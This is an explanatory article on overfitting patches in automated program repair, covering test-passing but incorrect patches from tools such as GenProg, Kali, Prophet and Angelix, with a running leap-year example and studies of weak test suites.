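# Overfitting patches in automated program repair, and what they imply for fixes to language models

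## How program repair works and when a patch counts as a fix

Automated program repair software produces patches, which are code changes meant to fix bugs, with little or no human help. *Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Pradel and Roychoudhury, 2019) uses "bug" in the everyday sense of a programming mistake that results in unintended behavior when the program runs. Research on repair grew quickly after GenProg, a 2009 tool that evolved patches for C programs. Facebook and other companies have since built repair tools for their own code, and newer tools use a language model to write the patch.

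A repair tool usually stops when it finds a patch that passes the available tests. A patch can pass them and still be wrong, as most patches from the early tools were. Developers face the same problem when they change a language model to stop an unwanted behavior and then judge the change on the prompts that exposed the behavior.

### Tests and oracles

Consider a function that returns the number of days in February:

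```
def days_in_february(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
        return 29
    return 28
```

The rule in this code is incomplete. In the Gregorian calendar, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. February therefore had 28 days in 1900 and 29 in 2000, but the function returns 29 for both.

A test runs a program on one input and checks the output. In *Automatic Program Repair With Evolutionary Computation*, Weimer, Forrest and colleagues (2010) define a program P as passing a test T if and only if T_oracle(P(T_input)) = pass. The test oracle, which determines whether an output is right, may be an assertion in the test's code (here, "the result equals 28"), a reference program, a specification or a person.

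Oracles vary widely in how much they check. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a bug in a Java charting library where the tests check only that drawing a chart raises no exception. One repair tool made the drawing method return before it drew anything, and the tests passed. More tests of that sort would not have helped. Software can generate thousands of new inputs, but it has no general way to generate the correct output for each one, which researchers call the oracle problem.

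A test suite is a collection of tests. Suppose the February function comes with three: 2023 should give 28, 2024 should give 29, and 1900 should give 28. The test for 1900 is a reproduction test, which fails on the buggy program and should pass after the fix. The other two are regression tests, which check behavior that worked before the patch and should still work after it.

### The repair loop

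A typical tool takes the buggy program and a test suite with at least one failing test, then works roughly as GenProg did in the version Weimer and colleagues describe.

1. It locates suspicious code by recording which statements run during each test. GenProg gives a statement a weight of 1.0 if it runs in the failing test and in no passing test, 0.1 if it runs in both, and 0 otherwise. In one program of 8,068 statements, this steered the search toward 34.
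2. It generates candidate changes at those places. GenProg deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or swaps two statements.
3. It compiles each candidate and runs the tests. The candidate's score is a weighted count of the tests it passes, and a candidate that does not compile scores zero.
4. It accepts the first candidate that passes every test, then trims away any edits that the tests do not need.

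A real leap-year bug froze Microsoft's Zune media players on 31 December 2008. A loop that converts a count of days into a year never ended on the last day of a leap year. Weimer and colleagues gave their repair tool two inputs that caused the freeze and five that worked. After the first round of random edits, the candidate they trace fixed one of the two freezes but broke four of the five working cases. It survived unchanged until the sixth round, when further edits made it pass all seven tests and the search stopped. The tool then removed one of the candidate's three remaining edits. On average, the tool took 42 seconds to produce such a repair.

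The tool has only seven inputs and their expected outputs to work from, and no information about calendars. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective on GenProg, that relying on tests alone was controversial at the time. Using tests let the tool work on ordinary software, which rarely has a formal specification, and tests have remained the field's standard guide.

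### Three families of tools

GenProg belongs to the family that searches over edits. It keeps a population of 40 program variants, discards the worse half in each round, and recombines and mutates the rest. The search is tractable largely because it assumes that the code needed for a fix already exists elsewhere in the same program. On average, a repair took 3,903 candidate evaluations and about 24 minutes. Later tools in this family replaced random edits with templates drawn from human fixes, such as "add a check that this object is not null". Deletion is among the simplest edits available to GenProg, and deleting the whole `if` statement from the February function, which takes a single edit, leaves a function that always returns 28.

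Constraint-based tools instead derive what the new code must do, then solve for code that does it. Nguyen, Qi and colleagues (2013), in *SemFix*, wrote the requirement to pass the tests as a logical constraint and solved it. Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury (2016), in *Angelix*, call SemFix the first tool of this kind. The simplest version of the procedure is in Nopol, a tool for repairing faulty conditions in Java programs, which Xuan, Martinez and colleagues (2018) describe in *Nopol*. Nopol forces a condition to be true, then false, during the failing test. If one of those values makes the test pass, the new condition must produce that value there. Nopol then runs the whole suite and records the values of the variables at that point. A constraint solver looks for an expression that yields the needed value in every recorded case, and Nopol turns the expression into code and reruns the suite.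 In a greatest common divisor function, the check `u * v == 0` gave the wrong result when the product overflowed, and Nopol replaced it with `u == 0 || v == 0`.

A patch found by solving a constraint can still be wrong, because the constraint comes from the same tests that guide random editing. For the February function, the new condition must be false for 2023, true for 2024 and false for 1900. Both the real leap-year rule and `year > 2023` satisfy that constraint. Xuan and colleagues explicitly assume that the test suite is "good enough to thoroughly model the program".

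The remaining family of tools learns from past code. Some early tools ranked candidate patches by how much they resembled human code, and others trained a neural network to turn buggy code directly into fixed code. Le Goues, Pradel and Roychoudhury report that one such network fixed real defects in 9% of cases. Large language models now dominate this family. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) catalogs 66 systems released between January 2022 and April 2026 and sorts them by where the repair ability mainly lies: in extra training for repair, in the prompt, in a fixed, designer-written workflow, or in the model's own choice of the next step, as with coding agents. A language model can read a bug report and propose a patch without running anything. Test results still commonly help decide which patch to keep, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note for two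 widely used systems in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*.

### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

In *Program Repair*, Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) write that a good patch should make the failing tests pass, keep the other tests in the suite passing, and generalize beyond the suite. A patch that meets the first two conditions is plausible, meaning that it passes every test in the suite used to accept it. A correct patch gives the program its intended behavior on all relevant inputs, tested or not. An overfitting patch is plausible but not correct.

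Running the test suite shows whether a patch is plausible. Correctness is harder to define, and researchers word it differently. Gao and colleagues require a patch to behave the same way as an actual developer's fix, while Xiong and colleagues say a correct patch "fixes and only fixes the bug". The test suite can't show that a patch meets either definition.

Here are four patches for the February function:

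- Patch A adds a special case: if the year is 1900, return 28.
- Patch B excludes every century year from the leap years.
- Patch C always returns 28.
- Patch D excludes century years unless they divide by 400.

The suite contains only the first three tests in the table. The years 2000 and 2100 are there to show what it misses.

| Version | 2023 gives 28 | 2024 gives 29 | 1900 gives 28 | 2000 gives 29 (not in suite) | 2100 gives 28 (not in suite) | Status |
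|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | buggy |
| Patch A | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | overfitting |
| Patch B | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | overfitting |
| Patch C | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | not plausible |
| Patch D | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | correct |

Patches A, B and D have identical results on the suite, so a tool that uses only those results has no basis for choosing D and will keep whichever of the three it generates first. Patch A leaves most of the bug in place, since 2100 still gives 29. Patch B fixes 2100 but breaks 2000, which the original function got right. Gao and colleagues count both incomplete fixes and new errors as overfitting.

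Patch C fails only because the suite includes a test for 2024. Without that test, C would also be plausible, even though it removes leap years from the function altogether. Whether a patch is plausible therefore depends on the suite as well as the code.

Adding tests helps, up to a point. A test for 2000 rules out B and a test for 2100 rules out A, but a version of Patch A with special cases for both 1900 and 2100 would pass all five tests and fail on 2200. More generally, if a finite test suite leaves any relevant input untested, a correct program can be changed to return a wrong answer for that input alone and still pass all the tests it passed before. Le Goues, Pradel and Roychoudhury give an extreme example in which the "repair" to a function that classifies triangles is a list of the tested triangles with their expected answers, which is useless for any other triangle.

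The exception is a test suite that covers every relevant input. If the year is a 32-bit integer, that means about 4.3 billion tests, and someone would have to supply the right answer for each. A program that could supply those answers would already be a correct version of the function.

Under this definition, whether a patch is correct can depend on which inputs are relevant. If the February function only ever receives years from 1900 to 2099, Patch A is correct, because 1900 is the only year in that range that the original gets wrong. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues discuss a similar case, a GenProg patch for the directory server OpenLDAP. The patch removed a faulty loop that handled very large request tags, and this limited tags to 127, while the developers' own fix had no such limit. OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice.

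### How far the comparison with statistics holds

The term "overfitting" comes from statistics and machine learning, where a model can match the data used to build it but do badly on new data. The usual check is to set some data aside. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) applied this check to program repair in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They collected 998 buggy student versions of six small programs, each with two independent test suites. The course instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's requirements, and a tool generated most of the other to cover every branch of a reference solution. Smith and colleagues let repair tools use one suite and graded the patches on the other. The tests used for grading are called held-out tests because neither their content nor their results influenced how the patch was made or chosen. The median GenProg patch passed all of the instructor's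 tests that the tool had used and 75% of the held-out ones.

The borrowed idea of held-out tests is useful, but overfitting in program repair differs from overfitting in statistics in several ways. A statistical model often overfits by fitting noise in its data. The three February tests contain no noise, since every expected answer is right. Patches A and B overfit because no test covers the years on which they fail.

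Statisticians prefer to draw held-out data at random from the cases where the model will be used, so that the error rate on that data estimates the error rate in use. Developers choose tests deliberately, often to cover boundary cases or past bugs, so a patch that passes 75% of a test suite may fail for far more or far fewer than a quarter of users.

The standard of success also differs. A statistical model is good if its average error is low, but a patch is incorrect if it gives even one wrong answer on a relevant input. From 2001 to 2400, Patch B is wrong only in 2400. Patch A is wrong in 2100, 2200 and 2300, the same years that the unpatched function gets wrong. Both patches therefore have a very low average error. A held-out set of 100 years drawn at random from that period would miss Patch B's mistake about 78% of the time and all of Patch A's about 47% of the time, while a single test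 can expose either patch if it uses the right century year.

Finally, simplicity gives patches less protection against overfitting than it tends to give statistical models. Smith and colleagues trimmed GenProg's patches to the edits that the tests required, and the overfitting did not decrease. The February function suggests one reason, as Patch C leaves the shortest program of the four by always returning 28.

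## How patches pass the tests without fixing the bug

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that the repair tool GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters, for about $8 each. After a group at MIT checked the patches, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) concluded that GenProg had correctly fixed 2 of the 105.

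Wrong patches often passed because the checks did not test the program's output. Most of the patches that did produce the expected outputs had removed the code that the failing test used.

### From reported to correct

The study covered GenProg and two tools built on it. RSRepair replaces GenProg's evolutionary search with a random one, and its developers had tried it on 24 of GenProg's 55 reported successes. AE tries single edits one at a time and skips any it recognizes as equivalent to one already tested.

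Qi and colleagues applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the inputs in the tool's own test suite and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They counted a patch as plausible only if every output was correct, and then analyzed by hand what each plausible patch did.

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
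|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

The RSRepair row covers only the first five patches for each bug.

For every patch they called incorrect, Qi and colleagues had a test that the patched program fails, so these verdicts rest on more than their opinion. Where they had to write a new test, the developers' own version of the program passes it.

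Qi and colleagues found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to the programs. GenProg's developers had collected the 105 by searching each project's history for a version that passed tests an earlier version failed, as described in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* (Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues, 2015). This search finds bug fixes, but it also finds new features and other deliberate changes.

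Both of GenProg's correct patches deleted code. In Python, it removed support for two-digit years, which the developers had also decided to drop. In PHP, it removed an obsolete check, as the developers did. AE made the same two deletions and also correctly fixed a bug in PHP's handling of web addresses. This was the only correct patch from the three tools to add code, and AE copied that code from a few lines further down.

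### Checks that ignored the output

Some repair tools that were meant to accept only patches that pass every test still reported implausible patches, which fail at least one. Qi and colleagues traced these failures to weak proxies, their term for acceptance checks that look at some easier property instead of the program's output. All 304 of GenProg's implausible patches were for two programs, libtiff and PHP.

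Libtiff is a library for reading and writing TIFF images. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only the exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, which is normally 0 if nothing went wrong. A program that did nothing except return 0 would have passed all 73. GenProg produced 155 patches for libtiff, and 137 of them gave wrong outputs.

As far as Qi and colleagues could establish, libtiff's own developers wrote those scripts. They were a reasonable choice for their original purpose, because a maintainer might accidentally make the library crash, which the exit code would reveal, but is unlikely to replace it with a program that does nothing. A repair tool, however, will keep any edit that passes the tests, even one that makes the program do nothing.

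The PHP tests had a different fault. PHP's test script, which runs each test and decides whether it passed, is itself written in PHP. GenProg's test harness, the software that started the script and read its result, ran the script on the patched interpreter, so a bad patch could break the script as well as the interpreter. If the script exited with code 0 when it should have reported a failure, the harness recorded a pass. The harness also discarded the part of the result that signals a crash, so a patch that crashed the interpreter while the script was running could pass too. Of GenProg's 196 PHP patches, 29 were plausible.

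GenProg's developers tried to tighten the checks in ManyBugs, a larger benchmark that includes many of the same bugs. Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues observe that many test suites assume "cooperating developers". A common kind of test passes if the output doesn't contain a known error message, so an empty program passes. They therefore required every test in the benchmark to fail on a program that, for instance, crashes as soon as it starts.

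They nevertheless kept PHP's test framework, which runs on PHP itself, because they respected its developers' design, and they tried to work around its limitations. When Qi and colleagues submitted their paper, the benchmark still ran its PHP tests on the patched interpreter and checked only exit codes in its libtiff scripts.

### Deleting the feature under test

Reliable checks would have removed the implausible patches but would not have helped much with the plausible ones. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one statement or block of code, or inserting one `return` or `exit`. So did 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. Some of these patches looked more complicated because they combined several edits with the same overall effect.

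This happens largely because test suites are thin. Suppose only one test uses a certain feature, and that test fails. GenProg concentrates its edits on statements that run only in the failing test, which here means all of the feature's code. Deleting any of that code can't break another test, because no other test runs it.

The only remaining requirement is that the patch pass the failing test. If the bug is a crash and the test checks only that the program doesn't crash, the patch can pass by removing the feature. It only has to delete code in the right area, without adding the new code that a correct repair needs.

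GenProg's developers saw this happen with nullhttpd, a small web server with a security hole in how it handled POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. GenProg disabled POST requests when the test suite contained no ordinary POST request, but found a repair that kept them working when the suite included one.

Qi (2015), a master's thesis with the same title as the MIT paper, finds the same pattern in the first two GenProg papers, where the patches for 9 of the 11 programs were wrong. The patched `nullhttpd` answers every POST request with an error. The patched `uniq`, which should remove repeated lines from a file, treats every file as empty, and it passed because the tests checked only its exit code. One patch to `look`, which searches a sorted word list, makes the program quit before it searches, and it passed because the correct output in every test was no output. The two correct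 patches were for demonstration programs of fewer than 30 lines.

Such gaps are common in the test suites of established projects. In ManyBugs, the tests run only 25% of the statements in the buggy modules of libtiff, and 34% in those of gzip, a file compression program. The figure for PHP is 80%, but GenProg's plausible patches were still wrong for four of the five PHP bugs for which it found any. A test can run a line without checking its effect, so even high coverage doesn't show that a test would fail if the line were changed or deleted.

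Having more failing tests doesn't necessarily prevent overfitting. *Predicting Patch Correctness Based on the Similarity of Failing Test Cases* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a bug in a Java charting library that makes 22 tests fail. One repair tool made all 22 pass by inserting an early exit, `if (true) return;`, into the plotting code.

### Special cases and over-broad conditions

Some wrong patches keep the feature but change its behavior in a way that happens to pass the tests. Patches A and B for the February function are examples, because A corrects too few years and B changes too many.

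A condition can also separate the tested inputs correctly even if it has nothing to do with the problem. For instance, the condition `year > 2023` would give February 29 days in 2025 and 28 in 2020.

Some real patches have passed a test only because of how developers happened to set it up. The compression program gzip takes a list of files to decompress, and a hyphen in that list stands for standard input, which is data fed in from another program or file. One version mishandled the hyphen unless it came first. AE's patch made gzip read the named file a second time instead of reading standard input. In the test, the two had the same contents, so the output was right. If the file contains "hello" and the standard input is "world", the patched program prints "hello" twice.

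Another gzip bug caused an endless loop on a malformed archive. All but one of GenProg's patches for it overfitted to the test environment. They worked only with a debugging option that fills newly allocated memory with nonzero values. The test suite switched this option on, but ordinary users don't, so for them the program still looped forever.

A patch can even add code that makes the program worse. The program `units` converts between units of measurement, and an overlong entry could overflow the memory set aside for it. According to Qi, GenProg's patch leaves the overflow in place and clears the program's table of units whenever someone enters a unit that isn't in the table, so every later conversion fails.

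Constraint-based tools also produce incorrect patches that pass the tests. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*, Durieux, Martinez and colleagues (2015) examined 84 patches for Java programs from three tools: Nopol, a constraint-based tool that repairs conditions, and Java versions of GenProg and of a tool that only deletes code. They judged 11 patches correct and 61 incorrect, and could not decide on the other 12 without expert knowledge of the programs. Nopol patched 35 of the 47 bugs for which any of the tools produced a patch, so GenProg's random edits and the C benchmark can't explain the poor results.

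### What the wrong patches broke

A wrong patch can do more harm than the bug. The clearest case in Qi and colleagues' study is a security check in libtiff.

libtiff calculates how much data to read by multiplying an item count from the image file by the size of each item. If the product is too large for the computer's integer type, it wraps around to a smaller number, and an attacker can exploit the mismatch to run their own code. A check meant to catch this contained a mistake and rejected many harmless images. The test suite included a harmless image that the check rejected, but no malicious image.

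Both GenProg and AE removed the check. The harmless image then loaded and the tests passed, but the patches had reintroduced a security flaw from an earlier version of libtiff (CVE-2006-2025) that would let a remote attacker run code on a user's computer. This was more serious than the original bug, which only stopped some unusual images from loading.

The tools also removed an overcautious check from the FreeBASIC compiler. The check had been preventing a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data.

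Other patches damaged basic functions. One gzip patch left the program unable to decompress any file that wasn't empty, but it passed because no test in the suite decompressed an ordinary file. Patches to PHP and to the web server lighttpd also disabled standard features, and several patches removed the code that gives variables their starting values. A program patched in that way may pass the tests on one computer and fail them on another, depending on what the computer's memory contains.

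People reading the patches did not necessarily notice that they were wrong. In an earlier experiment, developers answered maintenance questions about code with some of GenProg's patches as accurately as they did for code with human-written fixes, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues found no indication that any participant had realized the patches were incorrect. They point out that most of these patches amount to a deletion, which may be why the code was so easy to maintain.

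### Kali, a tool that only deletes

If nearly all of GenProg's plausible patches were deletions in disguise, a tool that did nothing but delete should perform about as well. Qi and colleagues built one and called it Kali. It makes three kinds of edit:

- It sets the condition of an `if` statement to true or false, so that the same branch always runs.
- It inserts a `return`, so that the rest of the function doesn't run. If the function has to return an integer, Kali tries 0 and -1.
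- It removes a statement, along with any statements inside it.

On the February function, setting the condition to false produces Patch C, which always returns 28.

Kali ranks statements to choose where to edit. As Qi explains, a statement ranks higher if more failing tests run it. Ties go to the statement that fewer passing tests run, and then to the one that runs later in the failing tests. Kali then searches the top 500 statements without randomness or evolution. It tries every condition change, then every inserted return, then every removal, and accepts the first patch that passes all the tests.

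Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for 3 of them. AE had the same totals, and GenProg and RSRepair did worse on both counts. Kali had at most 1,700 candidate patches to try for each bug, while the other tools had tens of thousands. It usually found its patch in tens of minutes. GenProg also needed a developer to tell it which file to repair, whereas Kali searched the whole program.

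Qi and colleagues used corrected versions of the faulty tests for these runs. Even the corrected libtiff scripts missed some errors, and 7 of the 12 libtiff patches that Kali had accepted failed a manual check of the output images.

Kali is a useful baseline because it can't write new logic. When it finds a plausible patch, either removing code is the right fix, as it was for 3 of the 27 bugs, or the tests pass even though the bug remains. Passing the tests on the same bugs therefore doesn't show that a more elaborate tool can repair anything. Its developers would need to show that it finds correct patches for bugs where Kali does not, and GenProg produced no such patches.

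Later researchers have also used Kali to generate patches known to be bad. Tian and colleagues argue that any method for judging patches should easily recognize Kali's as plausible but wrong. A Java version of Kali produced the charting patch with `if (true) return;`.

In a 2025 conference talk on the study, Qi, Long and colleagues said they had originally planned to publish a new repair algorithm, not Kali, and that reviewers' comments led them to ask whether plausible patches were correct.

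### Running GenProg again with stronger tests

Qi and colleagues checked whether GenProg would have found correct patches with better tests. They repaired the PHP harness, made the libtiff scripts compare images or their metadata, and added tests that exposed the errors in GenProg's plausible but wrong patches. Then they repeated every GenProg run that had produced an incorrect patch, using the same random seed.

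The new runs produced 13 patches, all of them wrong, for one bug in libtiff and one in lighttpd. Qi and colleagues then wrote another test for each bug and ran GenProg again, and it produced no patches.

This result also addresses a possible objection to the comparison with Kali. GenProg's original runs ended when the faulty harness accepted a patch, so GenProg might have found plausible patches later if the harness had worked. In the new runs, with a working harness, it found no plausible patch for any bug that had previously lacked one.

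Stronger tests therefore blocked wrong patches without leading GenProg to correct ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that the correct patches may not have been among the edits GenProg could make. A newer tool called SPR could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could express only 3 of those patches. Alternatively, GenProg's search may have been too inefficient to find them. Most of the bugs came with a single failing test, so a candidate's score could not show whether it was getting closer to a fix.

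A repair tool's user is better off with no patch than with the libtiff one. GenProg's developers chose the 105 bugs, so the MIT group could not have picked them to make the tool look bad. The share of deletions might be much lower for other sets of bugs, though. Qi and colleagues expect deletion to succeed less often where the tests cover the faulty feature better.

### The case for patches that delete code

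A wrong patch may still help a developer find the bug. Of Kali's 24 plausible but wrong patches, 13 changed the same line as the developers' fix and another 5 changed the same function. In several cases the developers kept the code that Kali deleted but added a condition so that it ran only when it should. Qi and colleagues recommend using Kali's patches as clues to the bug, but don't recommend Kali for fixing bugs.

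They did not test whether developers benefit from such clues. Le Goues and colleagues, in their retrospective on GenProg, cite a 2024 study in which overfitting patches lowered developers' odds of debugging successfully, though by less than correct patches raised them. Developers might do better with a wrong patch if the tool presented it as a pointer to the faulty code instead of a proposed fix, but the 2024 study doesn't show whether they would.

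Another argument is that a damaged program may be better than a stopped one. One version of lighttpd shut down whenever its configuration file contained an unknown setting, and the patched version ignores the setting and starts. Other patches removed code that released memory incorrectly. The program then gradually uses up memory, but it may finish its work before the memory runs out. Human developers sometimes resort to this too.

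Repair tools designed to keep programs running tend to be more selective about what they cut. ClearView, an earlier system that patches programs as they run, learns conditions that hold during normal operation and intervenes only when an input violates one of them. A team of mock attackers tested it on 10 security holes in Firefox. It eventually closed 9, two of them only after its developers changed its setup, and the patched browser still displayed all 57 of the team's harmless test pages correctly. Three of ClearView's patches skip part of a function, but only when an input violates a learned condition, whereas GenProg's deletions apply to every input.

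Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, commented on a draft of the MIT study. The closest the developers have come to publishing a reply is a retrospective by Le Goues and colleagues, which doesn't mention the study. Le Goues and colleagues accept that tests only partly specify what a program should do, but they consider comparison with the developers' own fix too strict a standard, because any bug has endlessly many possible fixes. That is true, but it doesn't justify the patches that Qi and colleagues rejected, because each of them fails a specific test.

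GenProg's developers argue that how much a deletion matters depends on how people use the program. In one experiment, GenProg closed a security hole in PHP's text replacement function by disabling the replacement of single characters. The developers then replayed about 12,000 past requests to a real web application. The share of responses that differed by even one byte was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that a deletion may be acceptable when the security hole is severe and no human operator is available.

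The application in that experiment was a room booking system that called the function in 28 places. Eleven of those calls replaced longer pieces of text and still worked, and many of the others were in code that seldom ran. A few removed dangerous characters from users' input before it reached the database, but the application happened to have a second safeguard there. GenProg made the patch without any of this information.

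## Why search finds wrong patches more often than right ones

A repair tool can try thousands of patches for a bug, and usually few or none of them are correct. Even a test suite that rejects nearly every wrong patch can therefore let through far more wrong patches than right ones.

### The arithmetic

The search space for a bug is the set of all patches that a tool can produce for it. Suppose it holds c correct patches and w wrong ones, and a wrong patch passes the tests with probability q. About qw wrong patches are then plausible, as are all c correct ones. The chance that a random plausible patch is correct is therefore

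c / (c + qw)

With one correct patch and 10,000 wrong ones, a q of 0.01 means that 100 wrong patches pass the tests. The chance that a passing patch is correct is then 1/101, or just under 1%. With q = 0.0001, only one wrong patch passes and the chance is 1/2. Raising it to 99% would require a q of about one in a million. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem, because most positive results can be false alarms even if the test is good.

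The four February patches are a small example. One is correct, and two of the three wrong ones pass the tests, so q is 2/3 and the chance that a passing patch is correct is 1/3.

The formula assumes that every correct patch passes, which requires tests that have the right expected outputs and give the same result on every run. It also treats q as the exact share of wrong patches that pass. If each wrong patch passed or failed independently, the number passing would vary from bug to bug, and the average chance with q = 0.0001 would be about 63%. Some edits pass much more often than others, as deletions did for GenProg, so q depends on the tool as well as the tests.

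Another assumption is that the tool picks at random among the plausible patches. This holds for a tool that tries patches in random order and stops at the first one that passes. A tool that tries the most promising patches first can do much better.

If c is zero, every plausible patch is wrong, and stronger tests can only leave the tool with no patch. That may be what happened when Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with stronger tests.

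### Counting plausible and correct patches

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) counted the patches for two of their own tools, SPR and Prophet. They used the 69 bugs in the GenProg benchmark and left out its 36 deliberate changes. Both tools make the same kinds of edits, such as changing a condition or replacing one variable with another. SPR orders its patches by hand-written rules, and Prophet orders them with a statistical model trained on past human fixes.

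Even the largest search space contained no correct patch for 45 of the 69 bugs. Of the other 24 bugs, 15 had at most one correct patch in any search space, and none had more than four.

Long and Rinard then ran each tool for up to 12 hours on each of those 24 bugs and recorded every plausible patch instead of stopping at the first. In its standard configuration, Prophet found 2,849 plausible patches, of which 25 were correct.

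Prophet found about 22 plausible patches per PHP bug, and 6% of them were correct. For the other programs, it found about 285 for each bug it could patch, and 0.3% were correct. For three PHP bugs, only correct patches passed the tests. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's larger test suite, which had 8,471 tests, while none of the other programs had more than 773. Their explanation is reasonable, but PHP is only one program and may differ from the others in other ways.

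Prophet did far better than a random choice would have. Its first plausible patch was correct for 15 bugs, and SPR's was correct for 11. Long and Rinard also calculated how many bugs a developer would find a correct patch for by reviewing up to ten plausible patches per bug. Outside PHP, the number was five in Prophet's order and about two in random order. For PHP it was 11 and about 10, so a good order mattered most outside PHP, where the tests were weak.

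### Why a larger search space can produce fewer repairs

A tool that can make more kinds of edits can express correct patches for more bugs. Long and Rinard enlarged the search space in several ways. They let the tools edit the 2,000 most suspicious statements instead of the top 200. They also allowed conditions to use "less than" and "greater than" as well as "equal" and "not equal", and allowed more elaborate replacement expressions. The table gives Prophet's results for the PHP bugs and the others combined.

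| Search space | Bugs with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch found first | Wrong patch found first | No plausible patch in 12 hours | Plausible patches found (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 200 statements | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 2,849 (25) |
| 200 statements, richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 11,415 (19) |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 1,346 (17) |
| 2,000 statements, both extensions | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 8,102 (11) |

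The three middle columns count only bugs with a correct patch in that search space.

Richer conditions alone did not add a correct patch to the search space for any additional bug, but they quadrupled the number of plausible patches. In the formula, qw grew and c did not. Wrong patches came first for eight bugs instead of four, and Prophet never ran out of time on a bug it could have fixed. This extension allows patches with accidental conditions, such as `year > 2023` in the February function.

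Allowing 2,000 statements mainly made the search slower. The search space became more than ten times larger, and Prophet ran out of time on four bugs it could have fixed. With both extensions as well, the search space contained correct patches for 24 bugs, but the first patch Prophet found was correct for only 6. Faster computers would help with the seven bugs on which it ran out of time, but not with the 11 for which a wrong patch had already passed.

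A tool can also make a correct patch easier to find by searching a smaller space. ClearView chose its patches using conditions learned from normal runs of Firefox, and according to Long and Rinard it needed at most three attempts for each vulnerability it fixed. Language models also bring in outside knowledge, but Wu and colleagues point out that sampling many patches from one creates more chances to find a patch that exploits gaps in the tests, as well as more chances to find a correct one.

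### One suite for repair and another for grading

Smith and colleagues showed in an experiment on student programs how the choice of tests affects the patches. Of their 998 buggy programs, 778 passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. They gave the repair tools a quarter, half, three quarters or all of those tests, keeping the proportion of failing tests roughly constant. The full suites had only six to nine tests, so a quarter meant two or three.

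GenProg and RSRepair each ran 20 times in each condition, for 62,240 attempts per tool. GenProg patched 60% of the programs at least once, and RSRepair patched 57%. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests. On average, GenProg's patches passed 69% and RSRepair's passed 72%.

Many patches made the programs worse. The more of the instructor's tests a program passed before repair, the more likely RSRepair was to break behavior that the held-out tests checked. In programs that had passed less than 75% of the instructor's tests, GenProg tended to break more held-out tests than it fixed, and it improved the others very little.

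Patches did better on the held-out tests when the tools had more of the instructor's tests. The trend was statistically significant, but the number of tests explained only a small part of the variation between patches.

The origin of the tests mattered more. Smith and colleagues swapped the suites, using the mostly machine-generated tests for repair and the instructor's tests to grade the patches. The patches did much worse, even though the generated suite exercised every branch of a correct solution.

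One student's program, meant to return the median of three numbers, shows how this can happen. It failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg added a rule that usually returned the third number when the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six inputs in the generated suite, (2, 0, 1), met that condition. Its median is the third number, so the patch passed. But for (6, 2, 8), the patched program returned 8 instead of 6. The original program had passed six of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched one passed five.

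The swap changed the tests used for grading as well as those used for repair. If the instructor's tests were more demanding, patches graded on them would score lower even if they were no worse. The median example still shows that a suite can reach every branch of a correct program and miss an obvious mistake.

Trimming the patches did not reduce overfitting, and combining them barely helped. Smith and colleagues merged several patches for the same bug into one program that returned the most common answer. This gave no significant improvement for GenProg and a negligible one for RSRepair, because the patches were too similar to outvote one another's errors.

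The students overfitted too. They could submit their homework repeatedly, and after each attempt they learned how many of the instructor's tests it had passed, but didn't see the tests themselves. Many final versions passed the instructor's tests but failed held-out ones. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' fixes and the tools' patches. This doesn't show that the two were equally good, and professional developers might have done better than beginners. The students also had the written assignment, which the tools did not.

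### Constraint solving does not avoid the problem

Constraint-based tools derive constraints from the tests instead of picking edits at random, but many wrong expressions can satisfy those constraints. *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (Le, Thung and colleagues, 2018) tested four such tools: SemFix, Angelix, and two versions of Angelix with a different solver for writing the new expression.

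They used some of the same student programs and about 650 faulty entries from a programming contest. They chose contest bugs that suited these tools, such as a wrong comparison or a condition that was too strict. Each contest program also had two test suites, one available to contestants and one only the organizers could use. The table shows how many of each tool's patches failed at least one held-out test.

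| Tool | Student programs | Contest programs |
|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 61 of 81 (75%) | 44 of 81 (54%) |
| Angelix with the CVC4 solver | 57 of 71 (80%) | 76 of 91 (84%) |
| Angelix with an enumerative solver | 48 of 59 (81%) | 80 of 92 (87%) |
| SemFix | 86 of 99 (87%) | 38 of 56 (68%) |
| All four | 252 of 310 (81%) | 238 of 320 (74%) |

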